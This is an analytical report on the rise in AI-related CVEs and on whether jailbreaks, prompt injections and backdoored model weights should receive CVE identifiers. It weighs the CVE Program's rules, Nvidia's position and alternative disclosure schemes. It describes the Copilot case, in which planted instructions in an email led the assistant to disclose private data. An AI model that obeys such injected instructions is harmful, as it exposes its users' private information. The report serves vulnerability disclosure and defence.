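Some of the growth comes from recording flaws that people already knew about. GitHub published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to assign CVEs to older advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. GitHub's increase of 3,528 equals about four-fifths of the net growth in all CVEs between the two periods, which was about 4,300 according to Epoch AI's figures. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVEs to flaws no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 CVEs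 to 837 over the same periods.

This matters for AI software, much of which is open source and publishes its advisories on GitHub. But it explains little of the growth up to 2025, because Gamblin dates the expansion to late that year. It also cannot explain all of the growth in 2026. In May, Gamblin concluded that there was no "vulnerability explosion" and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year, but there were about 101,000 by 21 November. Lbath and colleagues trace two-thirds of the rise through October to six organisations, four of which (Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel) mainly record flaws in their own products.

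For AI software, Kaspersky's count is a partial check on whether the growth comes from assigning CVEs to old advisories. It draws on GitHub's advisories as well as the CVE list, so these assignments should affect it less, yet it shows the steepest rise of all the counts.

The number of CNAs has grown too. Gamblin's annual reviews list 346 for 2023, of which 250 published at least one CVE that year, and 433 for 2024, of which 350 did. Active CNAs increased by 40% in a year when CVEs rose by 39%, though the match may be a coincidence.

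In April 2026, NIST began analysing only selected CVEs, which did not change the number of CVEs. It had analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. It therefore moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told The Hacker News (2026) that, for organisations that rely on NIST, a significant portion of vulnerabilities now seemed to have no clear path to analysis.

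NIST still prioritises "critical software", which AlgeriaTech News says means products with elevated privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. Many small AI tools probably neither meet that definition nor run on federal systems. Their vulnerabilities may still have severity scores. Epoch AI, which uses the CNA's own score first, is missing scores for only about 5 to 9% of CVEs in each month from August to November 2026. But in many cases nobody at NIST has checked the score.

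### Do more CVEs mean more danger?

Attackers have used few of the recorded flaws in AI products. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of its roughly 1,250 CVEs, or about 50. The number that attackers have used is probably lower, because Expel counts published demonstrations and forecasts from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as evidence, along with news of attacks and CISA's list of exploited flaws. The figure also looks rough, because nine of the ten products in Expel's main table have exactly three CVEs with such evidence. Expel may have picked a top three for each product rather than counted them all.

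For software in general, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. This share is not directly comparable with Expel's 4.2% because VulnCheck uses a stricter definition. It fell from 1.9% a year earlier because the number of published CVEs rose by nearly half, while the number of exploited flaws rose by only about a tenth, from the roughly 450 implied by the earlier ratio. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools.

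A high severity score is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. None of the 758 CVEs from huntr's AI program is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, although more than two-thirds are rated high or critical.

Langflow is the main counterexample. CISA added its flaw CVE-2026-33017 to the list on 25 March 2026. Expel explains that Langflow would run code for a user without checking who the user was. Another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291, let a malicious website open in a second browser tab take over a logged-in user's session. An attacker needs only one such flaw, however many harmless ones are also disclosed. A CVE may also come too late to warn users. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, reports that 23% of exploited flaws showed evidence of attacks on or before the day their CVE appeared.

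Gamblin argues that the number of CVEs is a poor measure of the work that defenders face. Gamblin forecast that only 0.6% of GitHub's CVEs and 0.7% of VulnCheck's would be "actionable" between May and December 2026, meaning that CISA lists them as exploited or their EPSS score is above 10%. In a talk at the CVE Program's forum, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin added that the CVE list exists to name flaws and grows as more organisations report them. Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI take the rise in AI-related CVEs as a sign of growing danger, partly because more of them are rated high or critical, but the share with those ratings stayed level in 2025.

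Gamblin's threshold gives a less reassuring result for well-known AI products. Expel highlights 30 CVEs across nine of the products it examined, and 25 of them have EPSS scores above 10%. Those 25 make up about 4% of the roughly 600 CVEs Expel tracks in those products, but the true share above the threshold could be higher because Expel highlights only a few for each product. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since popular products attract more attackers than the average library on GitHub. Results also differ greatly between products. All six highlighted Langflow flaws exceed the threshold, but none of the three in OpenClaw does, even though OpenClaw's CVEs more than doubled the Talos count for the first half of 2026.

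## Should flaws in AI models get CVE identifiers?

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning itself had CVE identifiers. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where the CERT Coordination Center helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws and assigns CVE identifiers as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

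Their first thought experiment was about gradient descent, an algorithm that trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The center had already published a warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under the rules of the time, the problem deserved a single CVE, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. Several of them and the center's analysts nevertheless saw it as a type of weakness, which would belong in the CWE catalogue. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for a fix. The severity score was also implausible, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case. Since the algorithm might steer a car, the flaw scored 10.0.

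The second experiment concerned individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known object detectors. A trained model has a version and often a publisher, and advice about it can be specific, such as switching to infrared cameras. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would come with an open CVE, and researchers might stop sharing their models as a result.

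Spring and colleagues made no strong recommendation. They expected the main benefit to be better communication between machine learning researchers and security teams. They also estimated that model flaws would add no more than several hundred CVEs a year, which is probably too low now that many more models are in use. Even several hundred would greatly raise the count of AI-related CVEs, since Cisco Talos found only 330 in 2025.

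### What the current rules allow

The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules for CNAs. The current version took effect on 25 August 2026, and five of its rules bear directly on AI models:

| Rule | Subject | What it requires of a CNA |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.3 | Type of technology | Must not use AI, or any other type of technology, as the sole basis for an assignment decision |
| 4.1.6 | Imperfect defences | Should not count a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw |
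| 4.1.8 | Tampering | May count a product that someone has modified to make it malicious |
| 4.1.9 | Separate flaws | Should consider whether developers can fix them independently |
| 4.4.3 | Unclear cases | Should assign a CVE if a good-faith effort leads to no clear decision |

The rule on technology dates from a 2024 revision. A presentation at a workshop that October summarised it as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", according to notes from the CVE Program (2024). That overstates it a little, because a CNA must still determine that a vulnerability exists before it assigns an identifier.

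A flaw that makes a framework run hidden code when it loads a file, such as CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, is an easy case for a CVE identifier. The flaw is in ordinary code, and it makes no difference that the file contains a model.

CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025, is a critical prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with planted instructions that led Copilot to disclose private information. The flaw allowed a loss of confidentiality in a named product, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

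Rule 4.1.6 would not exclude this flaw, because the harm goes beyond getting past a filter. The CVE Program's AI Working Group similarly suggested early on that prompt injections that merely evade detection should generally not get CVEs, while those that expose personal data or produce another classic security weakness could, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran.

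A change in reporting practice may also help explain why the Copilot flaw received a CVE. According to the workshop notes, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, even when customers did not need to take any action, because the assignment rules had changed. Before then, a flaw like this one might have left no public record. Many AI products run only on their suppliers' servers, so this change could account for some of the growth in AI-related CVEs since 2024.

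A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. If the model has no tools and no access to private data, the attacker gets forbidden text but no new access to anyone's system, so there is no obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The remaining argument for a CVE is that the jailbreak violates a security policy, which also counts under the CVE Program's definition, but it is debatable whether a developer's rules about acceptable content are a *security* policy.

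In October 2024, the working group said it would not assign CVEs for poor responses from a language model, but that a violation of a security policy could warrant one. It also observed that developers are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate.

Rule 4.1.6 normally weighs against a CVE for a jailbreak, since training a model to refuse is an imperfect defence. But the rule makes an exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques, so, oddly, worse refusal training strengthens the case for a CVE. A CNA would probably reject most jailbreaks of bare models, though a CNA that is still unsure after a proper effort to decide should assign a CVE.

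**Deliberately backdoored weights.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can trigger later. If someone tampers with a legitimate model and redistributes it, a CNA may, but need not, assign a CVE under rule 4.1.8. Under two other rules, CNAs must not assign CVEs to general-purpose malicious code or to flaws that someone built in for research or teaching, such as a backdoor in a researcher's demonstration model. The rules do not clearly cover a model that its creator trained from the start to be both useful and backdoored.

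### Nvidia's case against CVEs for models

Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping models out of the CVE list. According to Nvidia, proposed model CVEs usually describe a flaw in the surrounding software, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical property of the model, such as memorising training data. Only the first clearly needs a CVE. If an attacker copies a model by querying it repeatedly, for example, the model is working normally and the service should have limited the queries or the detail of its answers.

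Nvidia proposes two questions for any suspected model flaw:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the flaw unique to this model, so that a CVE would help users find and fix it rather than restate a type of attack that works on all models?

Nvidia expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning of training data that leaves a reproducible backdoor in particular weights, which are a specific file that users can identify and remove. Even then, it thinks checks on where a model came from are often the better remedy.

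The argument starts from Nvidia's incomplete definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition leaves out the part about security policies, and the case for giving jailbreaks CVEs depends on that part.

Its second question is also stricter than the rules, which do not require a flaw to be unique to one product. If there is no secure way to use a specification, CNAs must assign one CVE that covers every product affected by it. Spring and colleagues give the example of CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the MD5 cryptographic algorithm itself. Nvidia's practical point still holds, because administrators could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but those told that all language models are open to jailbreaks have nothing comparable to switch to.

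Nvidia compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's text. But developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, while language models have no equally reliable way to separate them. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, the CWE entry for prompt injection, explains that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. An application's developer can limit the harm, for instance by restricting what the model can read or send, but cannot remove the cause.

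Spring and colleagues point to a precedent in CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It probably passes both of Nvidia's tests, since recognising the right face is a security function and the flaw was in Apple's own models. But the CVE still identified a product that customers could update, much as Nvidia would want, so it is better evidence that model flaws can matter for security than that models on their own need CVEs.

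### Proposals for a different system

The position paper *Mind the Gap* argues that attempts to adapt existing vulnerability reporting to AI will fail because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. It considers some of the problems solvable now, but others remain open, such as who owns a vulnerability and how to protect a developer's intellectual property. The analysts who discussed gradient descent in 2020 also repeatedly raised concerns about ownership.

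One alternative is a separate list, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project that gives its own identifiers to failures of models, datasets and AI systems, including failures unrelated to security. A separate list can set its own criteria and doesn't have to fit a jailbreak into a format designed for software versions. However, companies' security tools and patching policies are built around CVEs. Spring and colleagues note that US federal rules on fixing "known" vulnerabilities usually mean those in the NVD, which accepts only flaws with a CVE. These rules therefore don't usually require fixing a flaw that is listed only elsewhere.

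Other proposals would change the reporting process. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose that developers publish extended model cards, which describe what a model is meant to do. Automated checks would help verify reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes over them. The cards would address the working group's complaint that developers do not specify what their models will refuse, since a reviewer could compare a model's behaviour with a published commitment.

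In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) call for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. They also propose shared infrastructure for sending a report to every developer it may affect, because a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others. None of these proposals requires CVE identifiers, and most would be useful whether or not the CVE Program decides to assign them to model flaws.

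### Four practical tests

Versioning is a manageable obstacle. A downloadable set of weights is easy to identify in a CVE record because the file does not change after its release. Spring and colleagues mention object detectors that had been available since 2016. A company may change a model it hosts without notice, but the record can give dates instead of version numbers. Derivatives are harder to track because other developers may fine-tune a flawed model and publish it under a new name, and users may not know where it came from.

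Reproducibility is a harder problem because most language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Such a flaw can still be harmful. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Nobody has set a threshold for how high the success rate must be before a flaw counts. The working group met this problem in 2024 when it discussed models that write insecure code. All such models sometimes produce secure code and sometimes don't, so the group suggested that a judgement might require statistical methods.

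The strongest objection to CVEs for jailbreaks is that it is unclear which jailbreaks count as separate flaws. Under the rules, CNAs should assign CVEs even when no fix exists, but the number of CVEs depends on which flaws developers can fix independently. When a CNA is unsure, it should assign only one. Training a model to resist one jailbreak often leaves close variants working, so a strict reading of the rules might give each model a single CVE for jailbreaks in general. This would limit the number of entries, but the one entry would stay open indefinitely and users would learn little from it. Backdoored weights do not have this problem, because users can delete the file or replace it with a clean copy.

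The rules are inconsistent for flaws that many models share. Suppose one jailbreak works on 50 unrelated models. Each model should get its own CVE if the models share no vulnerable code, but a single CVE should cover all of them if the cause is that language models have no secure way to separate instructions from data. The same discovery could therefore add either one CVE or 50 to the annual count. The rules are clearer for copies of backdoored weights, which would share one CVE, provided that weights count as code.

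By these tests, Nvidia is right that most jailbreaks of bare models should not get CVEs, and its exception for backdoors is sound. Products built on models can already get CVEs, but the critics are right that jailbreaks of bare models still need to be recorded somewhere.

### The unfinished playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. By that August, it had published the first of a planned series of blog posts on AI, and its AI Working Group was defining what was in scope, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on assigning identifiers, and members of the CVE Board (2025) wanted to explain the reasoning publicly first so that formal guidance would not surprise people.

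In April 2025, the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group planned a 12 May review of the first draft of an "AI Playbook" and of a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. The tags would have helped in counting AI-related records, because nothing in the records reliably identifies them.

In October 2025 the group presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered issues including unsafe deserialization and prompt injection. The group had concluded that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to Nvidia's position. Board members asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

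The program does not appear to have published the playbook. The notes from the CVE Program's forum on AI in July 2026 do not mention it, though the forum was mainly about flaws that AI helps to find. The rules issued the following month do not list any AI guidance among their companion documents or mention an AI tag. For now, each CNA has to decide for itself how to apply the general rules to models, and two CNAs could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same jailbreak.

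This gives considerable influence to developers that are CNAs for their own products, because they decide first. If such a developer rejects a flaw that is not yet public, the person who reported it must go through a dispute process. The August 2026 rules add one safeguard by taking away a CNA's right to decide first if it accepts requests only under terms that restrict the work needed to assign and publish a CVE.

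A study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product from a vendor without a channel has to find someone to report it to before anyone can decide whether it should get a CVE identifier.
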